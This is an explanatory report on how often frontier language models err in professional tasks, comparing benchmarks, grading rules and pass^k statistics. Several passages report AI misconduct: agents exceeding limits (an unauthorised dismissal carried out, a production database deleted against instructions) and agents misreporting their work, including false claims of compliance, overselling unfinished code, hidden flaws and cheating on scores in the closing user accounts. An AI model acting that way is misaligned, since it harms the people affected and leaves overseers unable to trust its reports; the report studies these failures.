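# Errors of frontier language models in professional work, and why better prompts do not remove them

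## What counts as an error, and what is a prompt-level fix?

Large language models are computer programs that write text by continuing the text they are given. Companies use them to draft letters, keep records, read contracts and write software, and the models make mistakes in all of these jobs. When a user finds a mistake, the easiest response is to change the prompt, which is the text that goes into the model, by asking more precisely, adding a warning or giving an example. This sometimes works, but to tell when it does, the user has to consider what sort of mistake the model made and what else changed between the first attempt and the second.

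### From input to output

A model reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves chance, so the same request can yield a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. According to a University of Virginia guide, a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, with low values giving more focused output and high values more varied output.

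Those probabilities depend on the input and on the model's weights, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers first expose a model to billions or trillions of examples (pre-training) and then refine it with worked examples, human feedback and rewards for answers that a program can verify (post-training). The input's maximum length is called the context window, which Anthropic's *Glossary* compares to working memory. A user can change the input in seconds, but the weights stay the same until a developer trains the model further.

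The input normally includes more than what the user typed. A developer can put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's request to set a role, a tone or rules. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and copies what it finds into the input. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, runs its actions and returns the results. A model working in a harness is called an agent. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the reasoning effort setting controls how much of this they do.

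"Frontier model" means one of the most capable models at the time of the study, and models lose that status quickly. GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2024. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) found that by June 2026 an open-weight model beat it on office tasks at about a hundredth of the cost.

### Four kinds of error

An error is a result that is wrong by a stated standard, and the error rate is the share of tasks, answers or fields that are wrong by that standard. Styles and Miller's benchmark provides good examples because it consists of 690 tasks in a small simulated office with a calendar, an inbox, a customer database and a task board.

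The first kind of error is the invented fact, usually called a hallucination, which is a plausible statement that is false or has no support in the sources given. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent an email to an address ending in "@example". The email tool's documentation contained a placeholder of that form. Models in 2024 often copied the pattern instead of looking up the real address, but by 2026 Styles and Miller saw this only once.

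Omissions are harder to notice, because an incomplete answer can contain nothing false. Several search tools in the same office return at most five results per query, and their documentation states the limit. When a calendar search returned exactly five events, a model treated them as the whole list, stopped searching and answered from incomplete information.

A model can also have all the facts and still misjudge them under a stated rule. One task was to book a meeting with a colleague, Dmitri, if he had overdue tasks. He had two unfinished tasks due that day and none past their due date. The model treated "due today" as overdue and booked the meeting. Some human assistants would have done the same, which is a reason to put the rule in writing. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, includes a written airline policy under which the agent must refuse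 to change a basic economy ticket and offer to cancel and rebook instead.

The last kind is unintended damage to material that was correct. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave models real work documents and pairs of editing tasks in which the second should undo the first. With a non-profit's accounting ledger, for example, the model had to split the entries into separate files by expense category and then merge them back in date order. Done correctly, this returns the original ledger, so any missing or changed entry is damage. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the frontier models of spring 2026 mostly altered it. Altered content is probably harder to spot, because a wrong amount in a tidy ledger is less noticeable than a missing page. It is a typical silent error, meaning a wrong result that comes with no crash, warning or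 expression of doubt.

Deletion can look like omission, but it removes material that was already there. Leaving a clause out of a new summary is an omission, while losing it from the contract is damage. Damage can also be obvious. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database although instructions in its prompt forbade this. Nothing outside the prompt stopped the deletion.

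### Where a fix can go

Someone who wants to keep an error from recurring can change the prompt, the system around the model, or the model itself through training. In the case of the five-result search limit, the documentation the model reads already stated the limit, so the prompt-level fix was in place and the error still occurred. Styles and Miller changed the system by raising the limit from five results to 200 for tasks that required counting items on a large board. A developer could also train the model on search tools until it learned to query again.

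Output format has a longer record. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) tested nine models on prompts that requested answers in a fixed structure. In the baseline condition, about 65% of attempts by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model rather than a frontier one, failed on a set of research questions. The system-level alternative is constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the required structure. Format failures dominated the original WorkBench results in 2024 but had disappeared by 2026. Styles and Miller credit both constrained decoding and more training on tool use, so their result does not show how much each contributed. The two papers also used different tasks. Still, a prompt is unlikely to prevent format errors as reliably as software that makes them impossible.

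A prompt-level fix changes only the text given to the model and leaves the model, the tools and the checks as they were. Such fixes include rewording the request, rewriting the system prompt and adding examples. They also include the popular tricks that Wharton researchers tested and summarise on the business school's *Research and Insights* page: giving the model an expert persona ("You are a world-class physics expert"), threatening it or offering it a tip, and asking it to think step by step. Rewording a tool's description also counts, provided the tool still does the same thing.

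Asking a model to think step by step is a prompt-level fix. Raising its reasoning effort has a similar aim, but it changes a setting and so belongs to the system. Telling the model to check its answer before it replies is also prompt-level, but running the answer through a test suite or sending it to a second model for review is not.

Automated retrieval is a borderline case, but it makes most sense to count it as a change to the system and to keep its results separate from results about wording. It only adds text to the model's input, which a user could also do by pasting the right document into a chat. But the help comes from new information and from the software that selected it, and a bad search can ruin a well-written prompt.

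The separation matters because developers often change several things at once. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that every test record the model, prompts, tools, memory, verifier, recovery policy and when a human takes over, so that researchers can trace a change in outcome to its cause. If a team rewrites its prompt in the same week that it adds a verifier, the improvement is not evidence that the new prompt helped. Parts other than the prompt can matter a good deal. For example, Anthropic reports that harness design substantially affects long coding runs.

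### Who grades, and how strictly

The error rate measured for the same work can vary widely with how it is graded. Software shows this most clearly, because programmers can grade it with automatic tests or by reading it. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI agents, without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that had already been accepted into the projects, and they approved only 68% of them, so METR adjusted the agents' scores to allow for this strictness. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate for the agents' changes was about 24 percentage points below the score from automatic tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has since been replaced. The maintainers rejected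 some changes for their style and others because the code did not work. METR thought better prompting and setup could probably fix many of the style problems, but the study did not test this.

Automatic tests err in the other direction as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of coding tasks, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details missing from the prompt and failed correct work; others checked so little that incomplete work passed. Frontier models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark, so if only about 70% of its tasks are sound, the models must have passed a fair number of the broken ones too.

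Flawed tests also inflate error rates on office tasks. In Styles and Miller's benchmark, one template always displayed "more than", even when the answer key assumed "less than". After they corrected the benchmark, the unchanged GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57%, so eight points of its apparent error rate had come from the test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

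The error rate also depends on how a study treats partial credit. *EverydayBench* (2026) splits each task into about four components and scores each from 1 to 5. Four frontier set-ups lost marks on 57 of every 100 components, but 72% of those components lost only one point. If only scores of 3 or lower count as errors, the rate drops to about 16 in 100. In the document-editing study by Laban and colleagues, a strict threshold makes the results look worse. After 20 edits, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 80.9% for faithfulness to the original, but it reached the 98% the study requires for "ready" in only 11 of 52 professional fields. The average may be more useful for judging edits to a recipe collection, but an accountant will want to know whether the model reaches 98%.

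All-or-nothing grading suits work where mistakes have consequences. *τ-bench* compares the final database state with the one correct state and gives a score of one or zero. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test on business workflows, likewise passes an attempt only if it produces every required effect and no incorrect extra ones. Both rules can still misjudge some attempts. Yao and colleagues note that an agent in *τ-bench* could process the right refund without first asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the policy, and still pass. The business-workflow test counts system errors, such as a failed connection, as failed attempts, so some of its failures may not be the model's.

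### One rate, different patterns

Because a model's output can vary between attempts, evaluators must also choose how many attempts to grade. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved on a single attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test ten candidate solutions and keep one, while pass^k suits a refund desk, where every customer expects the right answer. On one group of 48 analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), the model GLM-5.3-Flash scored 54% when one of three attempts had to be right and 31% when all three did.

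Models with the same pass@1 can differ widely in pass^5, the rate of passing five times in a row, depending on how their failures are spread across tasks. If a model always passes half of all tasks, always fails 30%, and has a 50% chance on each attempt at the remaining 20%, its pass@1 is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60. It has a 1 in 32 chance of passing a task in that last group five times in a row, so its pass^5 is 0.5 + 0.2 × 1/32, or 50.6%. If each attempt at every task instead passes independently with probability 0.6, pass@1 is still 60%, but pass^5 is 0.6^5, or 7.8%.

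| Measure | 50% always pass, 30% always fail, 20% coin-flips | Every task passes with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass^5 | 50.6% | 7.8% |
| pass@5 | 69.4% | 99.0% |
| outcome consistency (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.04 |

The last row uses a measure from Rabanser and colleagues, who point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random. They compute (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and average over tasks. A task the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task it passes half the time scores 0.

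The two models behind these columns need different remedies. Retrying and keeping a verified answer solves almost every task for the second model. Retrying never lifts the first model's score above 70%, because its failures are stable errors, meaning that it gives the same wrong result on repeated attempts at the same task. Switching to another model might help, unless the errors are also shared, meaning that different models give the same wrong result on the same task.

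A common shortcut, raising the average success rate to the power k, hides this. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so passes three trials in a row about 42% of the time (0.75³), and adds that by ten attempts pass@k approaches 100% while pass^k falls to 0%. This is roughly right for a single uncertain task, but it can be badly wrong for the average over a mixed set of tasks. In the table's first column, pass^k never drops below 50%, however many attempts are required. Real results can be closer to that column. The small coding model in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) solved 10 of 128 tasks in all eight runs, 83 in none, and only 35 in some but not all.

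Estimating pass^k takes more runs than one might expect. If c of n attempts at a task succeeded, the standard estimate is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. Eight successes in ten give a pass^5 of 56/252, or 22%, whereas raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%. The estimate also assumes that each attempt starts from a clean state. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that succeeding or failing on every observed run does not establish a true success rate of 100% or 0%. A model that completes a task half the time will pass three runs in a row one time in eight, and those runs alone would suggest that it can do the task reliably.

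## How often do frontier models get professional tasks wrong in controlled tests?

In the summer of 2026, researchers tested Claude Fable 5, then one of the most capable models available, on several kinds of professional work. It failed about 2% of the tasks in one test and 78% in another. The rates differ because the tests asked for different kinds of work and graded it differently, so interpreting each rate requires knowing the tasks and the grading method.

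### An office test that is nearly solved

The 2% comes from WorkBench, a simulated office that Styles and Miller revised in June 2026. They ran 24 models through its 690 tasks, giving each agent 26 tools and at most 20 steps per task, and then checked five databases against their correct state. When WorkBench first appeared in March 2024, the best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks. In the revised version, Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 came within three points of that.

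Part of this gain comes from corrections to the benchmark. A fairer comparison uses the corrected version for both models, and the error rate still falls sharply, from 43% for GPT-4 to 2.3% for Claude Fable 5.

Styles and Miller also revisited the six most common errors of 2024. The best agents no longer make format errors, invent email addresses, miss free calendar slots or change the wrong event. They still misread data they have retrieved and sometimes stop searching too early, though they do both less often than before. The errors that went away were largely errors in operating the tools, and the remaining ones have more to do with understanding the request and the data.

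Claude Opus 4.8 made such a misreading when a user asked it to check the percentage growth in engaged users since Friday and, if this was more than "average session duration", to create a task for a colleague and book a meeting. The answer key compares two growth rates. Opus 4.8 calculated that engaged users had grown by 0%, compared this with the latest raw value of average session duration, and did nothing. The key required the agent to act, so if the 0% was right, session duration must have fallen. A clearer request might have prevented this error, but the user would have had to notice the ambiguity beforehand, and the model did not point it out.

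In 2024, GPT-4 caused harmful side effects, such as a misdirected email, in 26% of its tasks, while Claude Fable 5 did so in only 1.9%. Claude Fable 5's score works out to 16 failed tasks, and in 13 of them, about four in five, it changed something it should have left alone. Fewer than half of GPT-4's failures in 2024 were harmful in this way, so harm has become rare because failure has become rare. Styles and Miller's own figures therefore seem to contradict their conclusion that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways.

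Styles and Miller themselves give two more reasons for caution. The tasks and their answers have been online since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training, and there is no private set of tasks to check this. The office is also much tidier than a real one. Its inbox holds 500 emails and its calendar 300 events, with no spam and no years of history. Styles and Miller treat the measured progress as an upper bound on real progress.

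### Work under a company handbook

A WorkBench request contains most of what the agent needs to know. In many jobs, though, the deciding rule is in a policy that the request never mentions. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 65 tasks in finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. Each task places an agent in a fictional company with files, email, chat and other services, and gives it a short request and a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Experts wrote ten base handbooks, and the task builders then changed names, thresholds and deadlines for every task so that an agent cannot rely on a policy it has seen before.

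In one task, the agent must schedule exit interviews for departing employees. It has to determine who needs one from a ticket board and a 41-page manual, apply the changes the manual's author has emailed, and find times when employees say they are available in a calendar that already holds 283 events. Three people need interviews, so the calendar must end with exactly 286 events, and the mailbox and ticket board must be unchanged. Programs check all of this, with no model acting as judge. Of the benchmark's 824 criteria, 28% cover things the agent must not do. Each task has about 13 criteria on average, and a run passes only if it meets all of them.

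Panavas and colleagues tested 30 configurations of 20 models, with four runs per task. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning effort passed the most runs (36.2%), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol (23.5%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (21.9%). Claude Fable 5 had just passed nearly 98% of WorkBench tasks.

In one human resources task that GPT-5.5 failed, the handbook allows only two named people to authorise a dismissal, and the day's inbox contains a dismissal order from a vice-president who is not one of them. The right response is to hold the request and escalate it. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run that Panavas and colleagues examined. It revoked the employee's access, requested the final pay and announced the departure on the company's chat. In one run it searched for written authorisation from the two named people, found none, and went ahead anyway.

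In a finance task, Claude Opus 4.8 mistook a junior analyst for the company's finance controller. The handbook requires a manager's approval for certain items above $5,000, but the approval for one $7,500 item came from the analyst who had incurred the expense. The model found the approval message and looked up five user profiles to see who had posted it. Although it had retrieved every fact it needed to reach the right answer, it misidentified the analyst in its written reasoning, cleared the item, and sent the real controller a message confirming that every approval was in place.

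Other agents skipped the check. A pharmacy task required laboratory results no more than six months old. The results on file were one day too old, and the file's name included the collection date. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request to the insurer without opening the file and reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. In nearly every failed run, the agent ended with a similar assurance, often citing the sections it had broken. These errors are silent because a manager who reads only the summary will find nothing wrong with it.

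The test is unrealistic in a way that probably puts the models at a disadvantage. They are instructed not to ask for clarification, and there is no simulated colleague to answer if they do. An employee unsure about the vice-president's order could have called to check. But the correct action was in that task's handbook, and the models could always have stopped.

Scores have since risen. Surge AI, which built the handbook test, lists results for the models of autumn 2026 on its *DAYJOB* page. Claude Opus 5.5 leads on the handbook tasks with 52.3%, so even the best model fails almost half of its runs.

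### Projects that took an expert days

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) made its tasks harder in another way, by requiring each one to be a whole piece of work. More than 250 professionals contributed projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. There are 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from accounting to brain imaging, and about 150 of them are public. Applying a colour filter to a video was too small to qualify, but moving a running cheetah from one video into footage of another race was acceptable. That task requires tracking the animal, cutting it out frame by frame, placing it in the new scene and matching the colours, and a mistake at any stage spoils the result.

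A program also had to be able to check the output against the expert's version. Many tasks have a gate, a condition the output must meet before it earns any points. For example, if the instructions for a cutting machine would cause a collision, the task scores zero, however good the rest of the work is.

In June 2026 the best combination of model and harness, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, earned full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks. Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code reached 22.0%. Most combinations solved none of the 38 hardest tasks, and the best solved one. Low scores are expected in this group, which consists of the workflows on which most agents scored zero. But the overall score of 24.0% is also low compared with the 82% that GPT-5.5 had achieved in the same harness on a widely used set of command-line tasks.

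On the easiest of the three groups of tasks, GPT-5.5 in Codex earned full marks on 38.1%, but its average score with partial credit was 64.7%. So it got a good part of the work right in many of the tasks it failed.

Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of one agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, by cause. They conclude that agents mainly lack knowledge of the field, because in about three quarters of the failures the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach. That is plausible, but difficulty with graphical programs may also contribute. About a third of the public tasks call mainly for a graphical program, such as a design package, and agents mostly wrote scripts instead. An agent might do this because it does not know how an architect works or because it handles a mouse and a screen badly, and a count of causes for one older model cannot fully separate the two.

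The newer models do much better here too. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the project, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first on its *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page, with 45.9% of tasks fully solved and an average score of 77.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. This version uses a new set of 122 tasks. On Snorkel AI's archived *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard, which covers 147 earlier tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra 34.2%. The change of tasks may therefore account for some of the apparent rise from 24% since June, perhaps five to eight points.

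### What experienced workers accept

The tests described so far use programs to check results. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used human raters instead. The MIT group took 6,648 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations, wrote up to two realistic examples of each, and had five models from a pool of 41 answer every example. People with experience of the job then rated each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it. A 7 means the answer is minimally sufficient and usable without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than that.

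Across all the models, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better than that. The error rate is therefore about half if the standard is average work. These figures understate how well the frontier models did, because the pool also included small and old models. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the share of frontier models' answers that were at least minimally sufficient rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The survey ends there, a year before the models of autumn 2026.

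Models succeeded slightly less often on longer tasks. When a task takes ten times as long, the log-odds of success are 0.27 lower, which is a drop of about 6.6 percentage points from the average success rate of 60%. Researchers have found a much steeper decline in software tasks.

These rates probably make the models look better than they are. Mertens and colleagues first used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model could save at least 10% of the time, which removed much of the work that models cannot do at all. Ratings also depend on what the reader notices. A worker who reads a fluent report may well give it a 7 without seeing that one of its figures is wrong, whereas a program comparing databases will catch a single wrong entry.

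### Medicine: what the advice leaves out

A count of medical errors is of little use without a measure of how much harm they could do. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. For each case, specialists rated the actions a doctor might plausibly take next, 4,249 in all, by their balance of benefit and harm. The researchers then checked which actions each model recommended and which it left out. The newest version of the study covers 20 general models, including several from the first half of 2026, and four clinical tools that retrieve medical sources before they answer.

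Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could do severe harm if someone followed the advice as given. The clinical retrieval tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have carried that risk in 37% of cases, more than even the worst system.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the model failed to recommend a test, drug or referral that the patient needed. What it did recommend was usually sound. Omissions are harder to catch than a doubtful dose, which a doctor can look up, because the doctor has to think of the missing item unaided.

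Wu and colleagues also wrote 1,000 variants of the cases, changing details that should not affect the recommendation. Every model did worse on these. A model's advice therefore depends partly on irrelevant features of the doctor's description of the patient, which makes it less likely that anyone will find one right wording.

Omissions also dominate in medical records. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared records of a senior physician's first ward round for patients with acute poisoning, some written by physicians and some by models. Records by GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced, contained 2.31 errors on average:

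| Errors per record | GPT-5.1 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.45 | 0.68 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Fabrications | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Total | 2.31 | 1.38 |

The model left out about twice as much as the physicians did, but the difference in fabrications could have been due to chance. Fabrications made up only about a tenth of the model's errors, although they get most of the public attention.

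A low average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one kind of case. Cortico, a health-technology company, publishes its own test of 900 cases, 640 of them serious. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 12 of the serious cases and GPT-6 Astra missed 14, or about 2% each. But GPT-6 Astra missed 11 of the 25 cases of pancreatic cancer, or 44%. If those cases are among the 640, as seems likely, that one disease accounts for most of its misses. A vendor's own test deserves some scepticism, and 25 cases is a small number.

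### Law: about half of the tasks

Invented citations in court filings are the best-known legal errors of language models, but they are discovered in ordinary use, where nobody counts the correct filings. Controlled tests of legal work cover more than citations. In one public task from the *Agents' Last Exam* collection, for example, the agent receives a billing register and must compute the fees allowed under a jurisdiction's rules, which it can get wrong without inventing anything.

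The largest controlled test that includes lawyers' work is probably *APEX-Agents* (2026). Corporate lawyers, investment banking analysts and management consultants contributed 160 tasks per group, and estimated that each task would take an experienced professional one to two hours. The agent works with the files and software a person would have. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.5% on a single attempt across the three professions, according to *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* by Mercor, the company that made the test.

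Problems with the tasks may explain some of the remaining 56.5%. Mercor (2026) reported in September that some tasks could have been more specific. It put the tasks through three audits and kept 80 per profession, each with one correct answer. It also began giving zero marks for "scattergunning", in which a model lists many possible answers to increase the chance that one matches. The new task set should lower the measured error rate and the new marking rule should raise it, so scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

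Other sources give similar figures for law. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score on a separate set of legal workflows reported by Snorkel AI, at 46.0%. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, legal tasks had the lowest acceptance rate of any group of occupations, at 49.8%, while the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair work had the highest, at 69.0%. The models, tasks and graders differed, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence. But models did not get much more than half of legal tasks right on any of the three measures.

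### Software: one set of runs, three error rates

The University of Waterloo's notice *Top AI coding tools make mistakes one in four times* (March 2026) reports on a test of structured output, in which a model has to answer in a fixed format that other software can read. The most advanced models reached about 75% accuracy and open-source models about 65%. The notice names none of the models, so the result is weak evidence about the current frontier. It also seems to conflict with WorkBench, where format errors have disappeared. Both results could be right if they concern different kinds of error, since software that forces a model to produce a valid table can't ensure that the numbers in it are correct.

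SlopCode Bench, a better illustration for recent models, has 36 programming problems whose requirements change as the work goes on. Snorkel AI lists three scores for each model, measured at 196 checkpoints. At its highest listed effort setting, GPT-6 Astra passed 136 checkpoints when only the core requirements counted, 62 when each checkpoint, judged on its own, had to be fully right, and 32 on the strictest standard. The same code therefore has an error rate of 31%, 68% or 84%, depending on the standard.

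All three scores are defensible. A programmer who wants a prototype cares about the core requirements, but a team that has to maintain the program for years should probably look at the strictest score, because each new requirement builds on earlier code.

The choice of test makes a similar difference. Claude Opus 5.5 solves 64.8% of the tasks in a command-line benchmark listed by Snorkel AI, and 16.6% in another on the list that covers changes to several files of an open-source project. Faults in the tests add to the variation in scores. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks in May, and most agents' scores went up. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, 12.1%, with no change to the model.

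### Why 2% and 89% can both be right

Several of these tests included Claude Fable 5, so its error rates can be compared to see how much the test matters. The table counts every task or run without a full pass as an error. The last two rows cover long-running agent tasks from Surge AI's leaderboards.

| Test | What the agent had to do | Error rate of Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Styles and Miller | A single request in a small simulated office | 2.3% |
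| Panavas and colleagues | Routine work under a long handbook | 63.8% |
| Sun and colleagues | A complete professional project | 78.0% |
| Surge AI, finance | Corporate finance, credit and investment work | 81.7% |
| Surge AI, healthcare | Clinical, insurance and pharmacy workflows | 88.8% |

Much of the difference arises because each task has many criteria and an agent must meet all of them to pass. An agent with a 92.5% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would pass a task with 13 criteria 36% of the time (0.925^13). Thirteen is about the average number of criteria in the handbook test, and 36% is about what Claude Fable 5 scored.

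Real errors are less evenly spread across runs than independent errors would be. Under strict grading, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 21.9% of runs on the handbook test and GPT-5.5 passed 21.5%. If their misses were independent, forgiving one miss per run would raise both to about 57%. When Panavas and colleagues did this, Opus 4.8 rose to about 46% but GPT-5.5 only to about 32%. A failed GPT-5.5 run was therefore more likely to contain two or more misses than a failed Opus 4.8 run, so models with similar pass rates can leave very different amounts of repair work.

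Treating the lenient score as the true one would be a mistake because, as Panavas and colleagues point out, the missed criterion is often an approval or a hold, the part of the job that the handbook exists to protect. A model can get twelve of thirteen things right and still be wrong about whether to dismiss the employee.

Tests also differ in what they grade. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, divides them into those that grade only the final answer, those that grade a document or other product, those that inspect the state of the system afterwards, and those that follow the whole workflow. If an agent queries a customer database badly but still reaches the right answer, a test that grades only the answer will not record the error. Completeness rules make grading stricter. In *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test of questions about professional spreadsheets, 39 of the tasks require every item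 of a set and forbid any other item, so one missing or extra row fails the attempt. The best model in autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Argon, gets 38.3% of attempts right.

How severe an error must be to count can affect the measured error rate as much as any other factor. The study by Wu and colleagues counted cases with a potential for severe harm and found at most 24.6%. The ward-round study counted every error and found 2.31 per record for GPT-5.1. If errors fall on records at random, which fits the spread that the study reports, about 90% of those records would contain at least one error. By the same calculation, so would about three quarters of the physicians' records. That wouldn't mean the physicians were 75% unreliable, and the models' figures need to be interpreted with the same care.

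Finally, benchmark tasks are not a random sample of everyday work. A test on which every model scores 98% no longer helps developers compare models, so the builders of new tests look for work that models still get wrong. In Surge AI's set of 50 tax assignments, for example, agents have to find problems in clients' records that the clients may have overlooked, and a run passes only if it earns at least 95% of the marks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with a pass rate of 10.8%, but its 89% error rate on these assignments does not mean that it gets 89% of ordinary tax questions wrong. The tasks in WorkBench, which are short and were generated from templates in 2024, are too easy to represent ordinary work. Ordinary office tasks probably fall between the two in difficulty, depending on how many rules apply and how far those rules are from the request.

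### How fast the error rates are falling

Scores are hard to compare across tests, but it is fair to compare successive models on the same test. All figures below come from the handbook study and Surge AI's leaderboards.

| Test | Earlier model | Error rate | Later model | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company handbooks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.7% |
| Healthcare workflows | Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.7% |
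| Finance workflows | GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.2% | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| Spreadsheet questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | Gemini 4 Argon | 61.7% |

On each of these tests, the later model succeeds at least twice as often as the earlier one. An error rate from spring 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how often a model from that autumn will fail at the same work.

Part of the improvement on the handbook tasks could come from developers training models on those tasks, and public scores do not show how much. Panavas and colleagues released all 65 tasks in a form that can also be used for training. Changing the rules in every handbook stops a model from relying on general memories of company policy, but it does not help if the model has been trained on these very tasks. *Agents' Last Exam* is less exposed to this problem because its builders keep about 1,000 finished tasks private and plan to rotate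 them into the public set.

Newer models are not always more accurate. In the WorkBench results, GPT-5 had an error rate of 15.7%, while its successor, GPT-5.1, had an error rate of 40.0%, worse than the much older GPT-4o at 31.0%. OpenAI's models did not beat GPT-5 until GPT-5.5, at 5.1%. Styles and Miller report the drop in accuracy without explaining it. A company that had switched from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 for this kind of work, with the same prompts and tools, would have seen its errors more than double.

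Progress looks slower when people grade a broad range of tasks. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continued, frontier models would do 88% to 97% of the text-based tasks in their data at a minimally sufficient level by 2030. They call this projection an upper bound, because computing power and research progress may not keep growing as they have. However, their data end in 2025, and scores on the harder tests have risen steeply since then. Even at the top of the projected range, 3% of answers would fall short of the minimum. Measured against the quality of an average worker's output, a projected 4% to 15% would fall short.

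## What do people who use the models at work report?

Test builders choose tasks they can grade. At work, people often give the models longer and vaguer jobs, and may learn only weeks later whether the result was sound. Their reports describe failures that a short test with a fixed answer can miss, though they don't provide an error rate.

### Work that only looks finished

The most detailed account by a single user is *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It draws mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which newer models have replaced. He writes that the models oversell their work, play down problems, stop early and claim to have finished when they clearly have not. He calls this misalignment because the models do not seem to be really trying to do what they are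 supposed to do. He grants that a lack of ability may be part of the cause in many of his examples.

The problem is worst on large or difficult tasks, on work other than routine programming, and on tasks whose results a program cannot easily check. Much of Greenblatt's work is like this. He often leaves agents running unsupervised for long periods, using software that divides a project among many of them. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of the problem.

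In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to make a program asynchronous, so that it could start one operation without waiting for another to finish, and to let users interrupt it at various points. The model wrote a plan that included testing. It then added asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program still used the old ones. The model didn't add any of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. Its report called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it answered that it had not. He told it to remove the old versions, and it did only part of that, again without mentioning the rest.

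Several of Greenblatt's other examples also depend on what the user asks. A model ran a script to set up some new computers, the script reported errors, and the model told him the job was done. Another model built a set of questions that were supposed to require several steps of reasoning, but the text of each question gave away one of the steps. The model displayed a neat sample without comment when he asked to see some of the data, but named the flaw immediately when he asked whether there were any issues. A direct question often gets a truthful answer, but the user has to suspect something before asking it. Greenblatt says he almost never sees a model volunteer that it may have done a poor job.

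On very hard tasks he also saw outright cheating. He had several agents work in parallel to raise a score, then asked another model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach got its high score by cheating. A careful reader could have worked this out from the merging model's summary, but the model did not point it out, and he wasted time tuning a merged approach that included the cheat. On some sets of tasks he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time, though he isn't sure how far that applies elsewhere.

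Other users describe similar behaviour. In the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a programmer reports that several times a week Opus 4.6 breaks something and then attributes the test failure to an older fault, almost never checking whether the test had failed before. The head of a security company says that when a model finds no real weakness in a customer's code, it reports trivial ones, such as a missing login on a service that was never meant to have one.

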